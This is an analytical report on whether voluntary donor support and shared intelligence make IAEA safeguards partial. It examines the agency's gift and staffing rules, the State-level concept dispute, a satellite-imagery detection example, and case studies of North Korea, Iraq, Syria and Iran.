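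## Whether donor support makes the IAEA partial

Donor governments can leave the IAEA short of evidence by withholding money or satellite images. Generous support might also make the agency partial, if it led the agency to look harder at a donor's enemies than at its friends. Russia and others have complained since 2012 that information from other governments, one form of outside support, could bias safeguards in this way.

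### Being fair and being believed

The IAEA is impartial if it treats countries with similar nuclear industries, agreements and records similarly, even if donors want otherwise or only one of the countries is an American ally. Scrutiny can still differ, and a country with an enrichment plant should see more inspectors than one with a single small research reactor. The agency is perceived as impartial if states believe it works this way.

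The agency can be impartial without being seen as impartial, or the reverse. If inspectors correctly measure a state's uranium with an American-built detector, the state may still reject the result because of where the detector came from, and other governments may take its side. If analysts order many more images of one country than of a similar one because a donor pays for images of the first country's region, neither country would find out or complain, because the agency sets out its approach to each state in an internal document, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

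A government that thinks IAEA inspectors serve its enemies has a reason, or at least an excuse, to keep them out. If inspectors are partial and nobody notices, a weapons programme could go undiscovered in a country that donors trust.

### What the Statute and the gift rules permit

Under Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, the Director General and staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency", and members promise not to try to influence them in their work. Under the same article, competence and integrity come first in recruitment, but the agency must also pay "due regard" to members' contributions and to hiring from many parts of the world. The founders seem to have accepted that a generous member could expect some of its nationals to be on the staff.

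Article VIII leaves the question of what information would be helpful to "the judgement of the member", so a government that reports a rival's suspicious purchases has no duty to report an ally's.

The Statute is stricter about gifts of nuclear material than about gifts of money. The founders expected members to supply the agency with uranium for civilian projects, and Article IX denies suppliers any right to "designate the specific project in which they must be used". Article XIV lets the Board accept voluntary money, under rules that the General Conference approves, and those rules do allow earmarking. Under the IAEA's *Rules Regarding Voluntary Contributions to the Agency* (2004), the Director General may accept money for a stated purpose if:

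- it fits easily into work that the agency's governing bodies have already authorised
- accepting it does not commit the agency to spending money it lacks
- the donor's conditions would not hamper the work
- the conditions are consistent with the Statute

The tests for gifts of equipment and services are similar but omit the one about hampering the work. Any other offer goes to the Board, which also receives periodic reports on the gifts the Director General has accepted. The Board wrote these rules into *The Financial Regulations of the Agency* in June 2015.

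The rules would stop crude attempts to buy influence, such as a donor paying for an investigation of a rival that no governing body had authorised. But they apply to each gift separately, so if ten donors each paid for something sensible that happened to concern the same three countries, all ten gifts would be allowed. The Board might notice the pattern from the periodic reports, but the rules do not require anyone to look for one, and several large donors sit on the Board.

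### Rules for staff whom donors pay

The IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), a guide for governments, describes the main protections. An expert who needs to see confidential safeguards information must be type A, whose salary the agency pays, so a government cannot keep its own employee in such a job. Type A experts work under the Director General's authority. They may not take instructions from any government, and they may not make policy or decisions.

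Type A experts are most exposed to donor influence when their appointments come up for renewal. They start with one or two years and can stay for up to seven, but each extension needs the agreement of both the donor and the agency. An expert who wants to remain in Vienna therefore has a reason to keep the home government content, even if it never gives instructions. Regular staff on fixed contracts also worry about renewal, but only the agency decides it.

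The same guide weakens the claim that requests always start with the agency. A donor can tell a senior official that it would like to fund an expert for a particular programme. If the agency confirms the need, it sends the donor a formal letter requesting the expert. The record would show a request from the IAEA, although the idea came from the donor.

### The argument that donors bias scrutiny

The charge against donor support has four steps:

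1. Donors choose which support tasks to fund.
2. Their choices affect what the IAEA can see.
3. Some of the states under inspection are donors' adversaries.
4. The IAEA's scrutiny therefore follows its donors' interests.

Any donor can decline a task, and the American committee accepts only tasks that fit US government goals. The IAEA replies that it writes the requests itself, from priorities that its own managers have ranked. This does protect the agency, because a donor cannot make it study a rival's reactor if it doesn't want to. But the protection is limited, because the agency writes its requests with each donor's interests in mind, as GAO found, and sometimes at a donor's suggestion.

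How much donors' choices affect what the agency sees depends on the gift. Most of what donors supply, such as seals and cameras, works as well in Iran as in Belgium, and the agency decides where to use it. A few gifts concern particular places, such as the American fund for Ukraine and the British-funded information centres for East Asia and the Middle East. These could draw attention towards some countries more than others.

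Donors provide only a small part of the information the agency uses. In 2014 the IAEA told its Board that states sent it about 700,000 entries from their nuclear accounts each year, compared with around 150 reports of refused purchases of nuclear-related goods. The agency bought satellite images from about 20 independent companies. It described information that one state or organisation supplies about another country, including intelligence, as "a very small part" of the total.

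The number of entries is a poor measure of their importance, though. One genuine photograph of a secret enrichment hall would matter more than thousands of routine entries about reactor fuel, and the agency accepts that information from third parties can be important. Outside sources also matter more in countries with little or no declared nuclear material, where there is little for the state to report or for inspectors to check.

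Donors have adversaries among the inspected states, as the United States does in Iran, but donors and their allies are inspected too. Japan, a donor and American ally, has a new MOX plant that will require eight or nine more inspectors, according to IAEA officials whom GAO interviewed. The division that covers Japan's region has about 80 inspectors. This suggests that the IAEA assigns inspectors based more on where plutonium is than on alliances. It is weaker evidence about satellite images and outside information, because donors have more say over those than over inspectors, who are paid from members' dues.

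Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion follows only if donors' gifts also go mainly toward monitoring their adversaries and the agency does not correct the imbalance. If a donor pays for images of Iran, the agency can spend the money it saves on images of other countries, and the donor may have changed nothing. The agency can make this correction only if it was already spending its own money on Iran and is free to move it, which it may not be if its budget is frozen.

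Iran's case cannot show by itself whether donor support makes the IAEA partial. The agency has watched Iran closely, as one would expect if it favoured its donors. But Iran also enriched uranium to 60 per cent and failed to explain undeclared nuclear material, so an inspectorate without donors would have watched it closely too. A good test would compare two states with similar nuclear records but different relations with the main donors.

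### How bias can arise without a false finding

Funding could affect the agency's results even if everyone there were honest. In an invented example, countries A and B have similar nuclear industries, and each has one hidden site. Any single satellite image of either country has a 5 per cent chance of revealing its site. A donor worried about A pays for extra images, so the agency gets 40 images of A in a year and 10 of B, and is more likely to find A's site.

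The chance that one image misses the site is 0.95. If the images are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

chance of finding the site = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 87 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. The agency would probably catch A and probably miss B, even though its analysts had read every image correctly and nobody had told them what to conclude.

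If the agency finds nothing in either country, it would say the same about both, that it saw no sign of undeclared activity, but the statement about A would be more reassuring. Suppose each country had a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden site before the year began, rather than certainly having one. After 40 images with no find, the chance that A has a site falls to about 1.4 per cent. After only 10 such images, the chance for B is still about 6.2 per cent, more than four times as high.

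| | Country A | Country B | Each country, with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in a year | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Chance of finding a site that exists | 87% | 40% | 72% |
| Chance that a site exists if the images show nothing | 1.4% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The agency would also find more sites overall if it split the 50 images equally. If each country had one site, the agency would find an average of 1.45 of the two, compared with 1.27 under the uneven split, because each extra image of the same country adds less to the chance of finding its site than the one before.

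Real images are less independent than this. Ten pictures of the same roof may reveal no more than one, and no number of pictures will show what is inside a tunnel. An uneven split can also be right. If a defector had described a secret plant in A, the agency should take more images of A. Unequal attention therefore does not prove bias, but the agency must be able to give a reason for it unrelated to who paid.

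Neither the ban on outside instructions nor the gift rules would catch the problem in the example, because nobody gave an instruction and the gift was for an approved purpose. The IAEA's revised procedure for planning safeguards offers a better defence. It sets targets for detecting each step a state might take towards a bomb, and the IAEA intends these targets to make coverage uniform across states. If A and B had the same targets, the agency would have to find more images, or some other source, for B. But the agency has so far applied the procedure only to states with a clean record, and donors have the strongest interests in the other states.

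### The dispute over the State-level concept

States' main dispute about fairness has been over the State-level concept, a planning method in which the agency considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. Before that, the agency planned inspections mainly by facility. Its criteria from the late 1980s set how often and how thoroughly to inspect according to the type of facility and the amount and type of material, so two similar reactors got similar inspections wherever they were. These rules wasted effort on countries that posed little risk, and they were in force when the agency missed Iraq's weapons programme. But they left the Secretariat little discretion, which critics of the new method saw as protection against politics.

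The agency began writing individual approaches for some states in 2001 and first used the term "State-level concept" with the Board in its report for 2004. The disagreement became heated in 2012, according to *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), a paper from the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. That September the General Conference asked the Director General for a report.

Governments asked which countries the agency would apply the method to and whether it could check all the data it would need. The agency had to clarify whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use everywhere. At Board meetings from 2012, Russia in particular asked whether information from third parties would make safeguards biased and subjective, according to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American think tank. *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (Hibbs,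 2012) had already urged the method's supporters to resolve Russia's concerns.

The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the report that the General Conference had requested, named six factors that the agency considers for each state:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion
- the state's nuclear industry and related capabilities
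- the competence of the authority that keeps its nuclear accounts
- whether the agency can use measures such as remote monitoring there
- how well the state cooperates
- the agency's past experience in the state

The agency promised that these factors excluded "political or other extraneous considerations". When it works out how a state could obtain material for a bomb, it does not judge whether the state intends to.

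Cooperation is harder to measure than the type of agreement or the size of a nuclear industry, which are matters of fact. The agency gave examples, such as whether declarations are complete and on time, but someone still has to decide whether a late answer is due to obstruction or a shortage of staff. A donor could not dictate that judgement, but staff who have read a donor's intelligence about a state might judge that state more harshly.

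The eleven-page document did not satisfy the Board, and several members asked for more. At the General Conference that autumn, many states objected to the yearly safeguards resolution's wording on the concept, according to *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on Arms Control Law, a blog that shared their concerns. The Secretariat then held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014.

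The figures above on accounting entries and image suppliers come from the longer document that followed in August 2014. In it the IAEA promised that the method would create no new rights or obligations and that staff could not add to the list of six factors. It also promised that the Secretariat would check information from third parties and compare it with everything else it knew. If the Secretariat decided to follow something up, it would first raise the matter with the state concerned. The agency acknowledged that some of the third-party information it had received had turned out not to be credible.

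These commitments deal well with false information but do much less about selective sharing, because the agency cannot test a tip that a government chose not to send. Governments with large intelligence services are likely to know and share more about their adversaries than about their allies. Russia's complaint is strongest on this point, and it applies to donors' gifts as well as to intelligence. In both cases a member decides what to offer, so the agency can be scrupulous with everything it gets and still be better informed about some countries than others.

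The method's defenders doubted the critics' motives. Rockwood (2014), a former IAEA lawyer, described in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* a "vitriolic" reaction to what the agency had meant as the next logical step. Rockwood thought some states were using the occasion to question measures in place since the early 1990s. The Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov told an IAEA symposium in October 2014 that his country had consistently supported safeguards and had helped create them (Berdennikov, 2014, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). The blog Arms Control Law, which republished the speech, singled out its passages on the use of intelligence for praise.

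US State Department officials later told GAO that the criticism was often politically motivated, and Russia has political reasons to complain, since it has often defended Iran. But the criticism can still be valid, and officials from another member country also told GAO that staff could assess the six factors subjectively and that the method lacked clear, measurable criteria. The IAEA has spent years fixing much the same weakness. In 2019 it began a project to make its assessments more consistent, which led to the revised procedure of 2024.

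Donors helped with that work. A US national laboratory helped to develop software that sets measurable targets, which leaves less room for human bias. Experts from thirteen governments, including Russia's, helped to set its standard times through a shared support task, according to the IAEA. This gave donors some influence over the rules, because a state gets less inspection if it is assumed to need longer to build a secret plant. But no single donor could easily have tilted the assumptions, because so many governments were involved, including some that distrust one another. In this case donor support probably made the agency more impartial.

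The new procedure has not led to many more inspections. The expected number of yearly visits stayed the same or fell for almost all the states where the agency has used it. The IAEA reports that by June 2024 it had written individual approaches for 135 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, and that these states held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in all states with such agreements.

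### Positions at the 2026 treaty review conference

Russia helped with the method but has not accepted it. In a 2025 statement, the Russian Mission to the UN called for safeguards to be "impartial, politically unbiased" and repeated that Russia was waiting for a comprehensive report on the concept. In another, apparently from the NPT review conference in spring 2026, the Mission called the use of State-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the Board had considered such a report and made a decision. "Experiment" is a stretch for a method that covers 135 states, but Russia can point out that the agency had expected to finish a comprehensive report in 2024.

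The conference at which the treaty's members review how it is working ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, for the third time in a row. Soldier of the Pen's *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post that compares the drafts, blames this largely on a paragraph about compliance. The United States insisted on naming Iran, which Iran would not accept.

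Two changes between the drafts bear on donor support. The first draft and a later one called on states with concerns about another state's compliance to take them to the IAEA "together with supporting information". The last two versions of the compliance paragraph left out this request. It would have endorsed the practice that Russia has questioned. Those versions also added a call for all members to ensure that the IAEA has the political, technical and financial support it needs. That wording covers both dues and gifts, so it does not address whether gifts make the agency partial.

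Most of these complaints are about information from other governments, and few are about their equipment or money. The main exception is the Group of 77's warning that heavy reliance on voluntary contributions could harm the agency's independence. The agency's reputation for fairness therefore seems to be more at risk from the intelligence governments share than from the equipment they donate.

### Evidence from other international organisations

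Outsiders cannot easily measure whether the IAEA's scrutiny reflects its donors' interests, because its safeguards plans and much of the evidence are confidential. Organisations that give or lend money are easier to study, since they publish who receives it.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, compares the aid that countries received while on the UN Security Council with the aid they received at other times. Ten of the council's 15 seats rotate every two years, and winning one makes a country's vote more valuable without suddenly making the country poorer. American aid rose by 59 per cent while a country held a seat, and UN aid rose by 8 per cent. The increases were larger in years with important diplomatic events.

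The increase in UN aid seemed to come mainly from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, which depends entirely on voluntary contributions and has traditionally had an American head. Voluntary funding may have given donors influence over this aid, but the study cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the appointment.

Donors can influence an organization without earmarking their contributions. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, in *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009), studied 157 countries between 1970 and 2004 and found that temporary members of the Security Council received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, could have exerted influence through its votes and informal weight. By the same reasoning, replacing every gift to the IAEA with dues would not remove American influence, because the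 United States would still pay a quarter of the dues and sit on the agency's Board.

Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg found in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023) that World Bank projects with earmarked money performed worse, and they blamed the extra administration that donors' conditions create. The IAEA's support tasks also come with separate reports and meetings for donors, so earmarking probably hurts its performance to some extent too.

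These results apply only partly to safeguards. An aid agency has wide discretion over whom it helps, while the IAEA has legal duties in every state with an agreement and, increasingly, standard targets. Governments also want aid but would usually prefer fewer inspections, so a donor helping a friend would seek less scrutiny, which is harder for outsiders to notice than extra aid. The finding that politics can affect how an organisation distributes its effort, even though its rules forbid favouritism, still applies.

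The UN figure of 8 per cent gives a rough sense of scale. If donors' politics shifted the IAEA's images by that much, the earlier example's equal split of 25 images per country would become 27 and 23. The chances of finding a hidden site would be 75 and 69 per cent, a much smaller gap than 87 and 40. There is no reason to expect the same percentage at the IAEA, but the example shows that a modest bias in funding need not produce a large bias in detection.

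The closest comparison to the IAEA's donor-paid staff is "gratis personnel", people whom governments lend to the UN free of charge. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping department relied on many officers whose governments, mostly rich ones, paid their salaries. Developing countries objected that this gave rich countries too much influence in the department, and in 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase the officers out.

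The United Nations rules that followed are stricter than the IAEA's about how long people on loan can stay. Keeping them beyond a fixed period requires the General Assembly's approval, and the United Nations must recruit regular staff as soon as it has the money for the posts. People on loan must also wait six months after leaving before taking a post in the Secretariat. At the IAEA, an expert can stay for seven years if the department and the donor agree. But the IAEA is more careful about confidential safeguards information, which it keeps from experts on a government's payroll.

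The UN case is evidence about perceived impartiality, because the objection was to who filled the posts and did not depend on proof that any officer had served a government's interests. The IAEA's members have not demanded anything similar, perhaps because donors pay for a much smaller share of its staff, or because few members know which analysts donors pay for.

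## Four disputes that test the charge of partiality

If the IAEA favored its donors, it would tend to believe what they told it about their adversaries. In four disputes, governments, including the United States each time, gave the agency satellite images or intelligence about another state. A conclusion that suited those governments does not by itself show bias, because they may have been right. It also matters whether the agency had its own evidence and whether later events supported the conclusion.

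### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The following month it declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The work took place at Yongbyon, in an unfinished plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Separation splits used fuel into plutonium and radioactive waste, and the mix of isotopes in each shows how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Inspectors took samples of both.

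Hans Blix, then Director General, told the UN Security Council in April 1993 that the samples of North Korean plutonium and waste did not match, like gloves from different pairs (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. There also seemed to have been several operations rather than one. The agency could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

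These discrepancies emerged in July 1992 and led the agency to take an interest in information from what Blix called "a third party", the United States, about places at Yongbyon that might hold nuclear waste. In September North Korea let two IAEA officials visit two sites. They decided that one had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. The other was a building that appeared to have one storey and contained military equipment. The agency later saw from satellite pictures taken during construction that the building had a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. More pictures, from that autumn, showed a likely waste store nearby disappearing under earth, with its road gone and trees and shrubs on top.

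The agency could not order its own pictures to check these, because sharp commercial images were still years away. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's oral history by IAEA veterans, says that intelligence agencies controlled the images the agency saw. But its analysts could compare the buried store with other sites, and its layout closely resembled that of a waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which inspectors knew well. Looking for waste also made sense. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

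In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of the two sites. Safeguards agreements allow such inspections when the agency finds a state's information inadequate, but it had never asked for one at an undeclared site. The Secretariat showed the pictures to the Board of Governors in a closed session, and the Board called for access without a vote.

North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. In its statement, reproduced in the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence and some IAEA officials of joining an American plot. It insisted that both sites were military. It also accused the agency of double standards for ignoring North Korea's demand for inspections of American bases in South Korea and tolerating what North Korea saw as moves towards nuclear weapons by South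 Korea and Japan. The agency answered that it could not ignore information about the sites because its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance.

This suited the United States, but the case did not depend on American pictures alone. Without them, the agency would still have had samples that contradicted the declaration and a government that could not explain the discrepancy. The analysis of the samples also relied partly on outside help, since the veterans remember that the agency had only just gained access to the most sensitive techniques.

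North Korea never opened the two sites, so nobody has established how much plutonium it had hidden, if any. It has since tested nuclear weapons, but that does not settle whether its 1992 declaration was false. Researchers were still studying the buried store by satellite in 2023 (38 North, *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon*).

### Iraq, 2002–2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The American and British governments argued that Iraq was trying to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme. Their evidence included Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, and reports that it had sought uranium from Niger.

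The agency also had its own suspicions to check. While its inspectors were away, it had used satellite images to look for new or altered buildings at Iraqi sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, told the Security Council in January 2003 that this could not replace inspection, and that the agency had been unable to reach conclusions about Iraq from a distance. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the text of that speech, inspectors had by then visited every building identified from the images and found no prohibited nuclear activity in any of them.

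The tubes took longer to assess. Iraq said that it wanted them to copy a conventional rocket. Inspectors collected design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and interviewed the people involved. The specifications allowed very little deviation in the tubes' dimensions. The agency traced these strict tolerances to measurements that Iraqi engineers had taken from a few imported rockets before 1987. Later committees kept changing the tolerances as the project stalled. In its March update to *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency concluded that the tubes were not likely to have been for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed to redesign them for that use. It did not clear Iraq completely, because UN resolutions banned the attempted purchase whatever its purpose.

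The Niger story depended on documents that appeared to record a uranium sale agreed between 1999 and 2001. Iraq and Niger both denied the sale. Iraq suggested that an official's trip to several African countries in February 1999 might have started the rumour. The agency obtained genuine letters from Niger's government and compared their form, contents and signatures with those of the documents. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency had concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were "not authentic".

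Four days later an internal American assessment, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), accepted this. It records that the United States had received the documents from a foreign government and had passed them to the IAEA only the month before, when the IAEA asked for information. The Americans had warned that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. So on this point the IAEA contradicted American and British leaders more than it contradicted American intelligence officers.

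The public disagreement was still serious. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003), in *The Washington Post*, reported that ElBaradei had also rejected a claim that President Bush had made in two major speeches. The United States, the agency's largest donor, invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. American-led teams then searched for a revived nuclear programme for more than a year and did not find one. In 2005 Washington opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but dropped its objection after failing to win enough support.

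Iraq is the clearest case of the agency contradicting a donor, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A Security Council resolution gave inspectors extra powers, and by 7 March they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. France and Russia, both permanent members of the Council, opposed the war, so the agency had powerful governments on its side. An analyst who doubts a donor's tip about a country that few people are watching has much less protection.

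### The bombed building in Syria

Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. The agency did not hear until April 2008 that it might have been a nuclear reactor (IAEA, 2010). That month the United States published photographs and accused North Korea of helping to build it. By then Syria had cleared and levelled the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and Syria then stopped cooperating on the matter.

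The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) sets out which evidence the agency got from governments and which it gathered itself:

| Question | From governments | From the IAEA's own work |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the building? | A photograph suggesting that Syria had disguised its shape | Commercial images from 2001 to 2007 |
| What was inside? | Images from two states, taken soon after the bombing | A radar image, bought commercially, that showed less detail |
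| What did Syria remove? | Satellite images of the clearance | Inspectors' view of the cleared site |
| Could the site cool a reactor? | | Inspectors' observations of pumps and pipes, along with satellite images |
| Was there nuclear material? | | Samples from the June 2008 visit |

The agency's own images were weakest on the building's interior, which mattered most. The bombing exposed the interior, but Syria demolished and buried what remained within seven weeks. Images from the two governments showed what looked like a large central hall, a round radiation shield and a pond for used fuel. The radar image was consistent with these features as far as its resolution allowed. The agency could therefore show that the governments' images were plausible, but could not confirm every feature without them.

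Syria maintained that the building was a military site connected with missiles and that the area did not have enough electricity for a reactor. It said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away. The agency found high-voltage equipment buried at the site. It also found that the pumps were not connected to the treatment plant until after the bombing, when Syria laid the pipe.

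The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and where they were found. Israel could have helped settle the question by providing information about its weapons, but it did not.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It lacked the evidence to judge three other places that its informants had linked to the site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, pointed out that the United States had said all along that the building was a reactor, but that the agency had never explicitly backed the claim. The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June, with Russia and China voting against.

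The conclusion suited Israel and the United States, but the agency also criticised them. It regretted that it had not received the information in time, and that force had been used before it could establish the facts. If either government had shared its information in the summer of 2007, the agency could have asked to see the building while it was intact. A supplier can therefore limit what the agency can verify by delaying information, even if the information is genuine.

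The Syrian case is unusual because the truth came out. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors access. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that samples taken in 2024 at one of the three related sites had already shown signs of uranium processing. In July 2026 Syria told the agency about a hidden store, where inspectors had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Al-Monitor reported that 55 tonnes of it was fuel rods. Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor.

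Grossi described the reactor as "almost completed" and of a type well suited to producing weapons material, but did not judge the former government's intentions (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). On 9 September 2026 the Board closed the investigation unanimously, to applause (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*, Associated Press).

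The agency was right about Dair Alzour, but images of suspect countries can also mislead. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* includes two examples. A supposed centrifuge plant in Syria was a cotton textile factory, and what looked like the foundations of a reactor in Iran belonged to a round hotel. Analysts already suspected both countries, and the same round foundations in a country not under suspicion, such as Portugal, might have attracted no attention.

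### Iran's documents and the archive

In 2005 the United States began showing the agency documents reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. They described work on a uranium compound, tests of high explosives and a redesign of a missile's nose cone, possibly to carry a nuclear warhead. The agency called these the "alleged studies".

Iran called the documents forgeries. It also had a reasonable procedural complaint. In May 2008 the agency reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran therefore had to respond to documents it could not take away and examine, because the suppliers wanted to protect their sources.

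By November 2011 the agency had information from more than ten governments, as well as from its own work, and judged it credible overall. But intelligence services share information, so those governments may have had far fewer than ten independent sources. The agency needed evidence that did not come through any of them.

Governments told the IAEA that Iran had put up a building at the Parchin military complex around a large chamber for explosives tests, and commercial satellite images the agency obtained were consistent with this. The agency asked to visit in early 2012, and images then showed Iran demolishing structures and moving earth there. When the agency received samples from the building in 2015, they contained just two particles of processed natural uranium. This was too little to prove much, and the agency said that Iran's earlier work at the site had seriously undermined its ability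 to check what had happened there.

The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, gave neither side everything it wanted. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued later. But the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and the agency found no credible signs of it after 2009. The Board closed the file that month. By then the agency's two main informants disagreed about the case, since the American government wanted it closed after negotiating a nuclear deal with Iran, while Israel wanted the investigation to continue.

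Israel reopened the question in 2018, when its agents removed part of an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse and its government passed material to the agency. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named another warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, and demanded an inspection. Amano, then Director General, replied that the agency did not take intelligence at face value. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium.

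In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more undeclared places. Iran refused, arguing that its enemies had fabricated the allegations about its past and that it had no duty to answer them. Commercial satellite images had shown what looked like an effort, starting in July 2019, to clean up one of the sites. Iran agreed to the visits in August 2020, and samples from both sites again contained processed uranium.

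Iran's objection is much weaker against uranium particles than against documents. A hostile government can forge a document, but to fake these results it would have had to plant uranium at several places inside Iran and guess which ones the agency would sample. Iran has at times blamed sabotage. The particles alone cannot disprove that, but sabotage at every site would be an unlikely coincidence. In 2023 the agency accepted a possible innocent explanation for the particles at one site, near Marivan, and stopped treating the matter as outstanding, even though Israel had supplied the lead.

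The Board's non-compliance finding of June 2025 rested mainly on Iran's responses to the agency's questions about these places. On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Britain, France, Germany and the United States submitted the resolution, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry denied any breach and blamed the dispute on American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

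The difference in treatment has a good explanation without politics: states that open their sites get their cases closed. Syria showed inspectors 73 tonnes of hidden uranium, while Iran has yet to let them see the uranium it had already declared. The two decisions are also consistent with political bias, since Syria's new government is on much better terms with Washington than Iran's is.

### What the disputes have in common

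The Iraq case rules out the crudest version of the charge, that the IAEA repeats whatever its largest donor supplies. Such an agency would have endorsed the Niger documents, or at least kept quiet about them. The IAEA's conclusions on North Korea, Syria and Iran were broadly what the United States wanted, but they are weaker evidence for or against bias. Samples from all three countries contained unexplained uranium or plutonium, and all three then restricted access, so an impartial agency would also have counted that against them.

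The disputes ended differently in large part because of access. In Iraq, inspectors could visit the suspicious buildings and ask for the paperwork, which let them show that an accusation was wrong. In the other cases they had to rely on whatever samples and images they could get, and the accused government's refusal to allow access became part of the case against it.

The supplier of a tip has some power even if the tip is false, because the agency may ask to see the place and a government with an ordinary military secret there may refuse. That refusal can lead to a finding of non-compliance. North Korea said that if it opened one military site, the United States would demand another. Blix offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets during a visit. That is probably the best available answer, but it requires the accused government to trust the inspectors.

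The disputes also provide little evidence about the subtler charge that donors affect which countries come under suspicion. All four states were American adversaries, and a case that Washington kept quiet about to protect a friend would never have become a dispute.

Allies have hidden nuclear work. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in 1982, without declaring either to the agency. The Board expressed concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. The amounts were far too small for a weapon and South Korea cooperated, so the mild response may have been fair. But when North Korea accused the agency of holding the two Koreas to different standards, the South's plutonium experiment had gone undeclared for a decade.

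Nobody outside the agency can tell how many such cases there are. The best evidence would be how many tips each government supplied, which countries they concerned and how many led to an inspection. The agency could compile these figures for the tips it received, but its records don't cover those that governments withheld.

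## Ways to reduce the dependence

The IAEA relies on donors for money and people, and on companies and their governments for satellite images. Reducing one kind of reliance can leave the other unchanged. Even if member states' dues paid for every image, the US government could still ask American companies to withhold them.

### Paying from dues

The simplest remedy is to use members' dues to pay for satellite images, the analysts who interpret them and the main software. The Secretariat would include the cost in its proposed budget, which the General Conference would have to approve.

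Sweden's nuclear inspectorate commissioned an estimate before the imagery unit existed. Andersson (2000), in *IAEA Safeguards*, worked out the cost of three sizes of unit:

| Size of unit | Staff | Images a year | Yearly cost | Share of the 1996 safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 3 | 121 | $841,000 | 1.0% |
| Medium | 4 | 244 | $1,437,000 | 1.6% |
| Enlarged | 5 | 297 | $1,700,000 | 1.9% |

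Images made up more than half the cost in each case, at roughly $3,500 to $3,700 apiece. In 2023 the agency acquired about six times as many images as the enlarged unit would have bought. Those images would have cost about $6 million at Andersson's prices, though many images are now much cheaper.

Even this plan relied on donors. Andersson left most of the training out of the budget because support programmes would probably provide it free, and suggested asking governments for two cost-free experts during the unit's start-up. Donors were still paying for analysts more than twenty years later.

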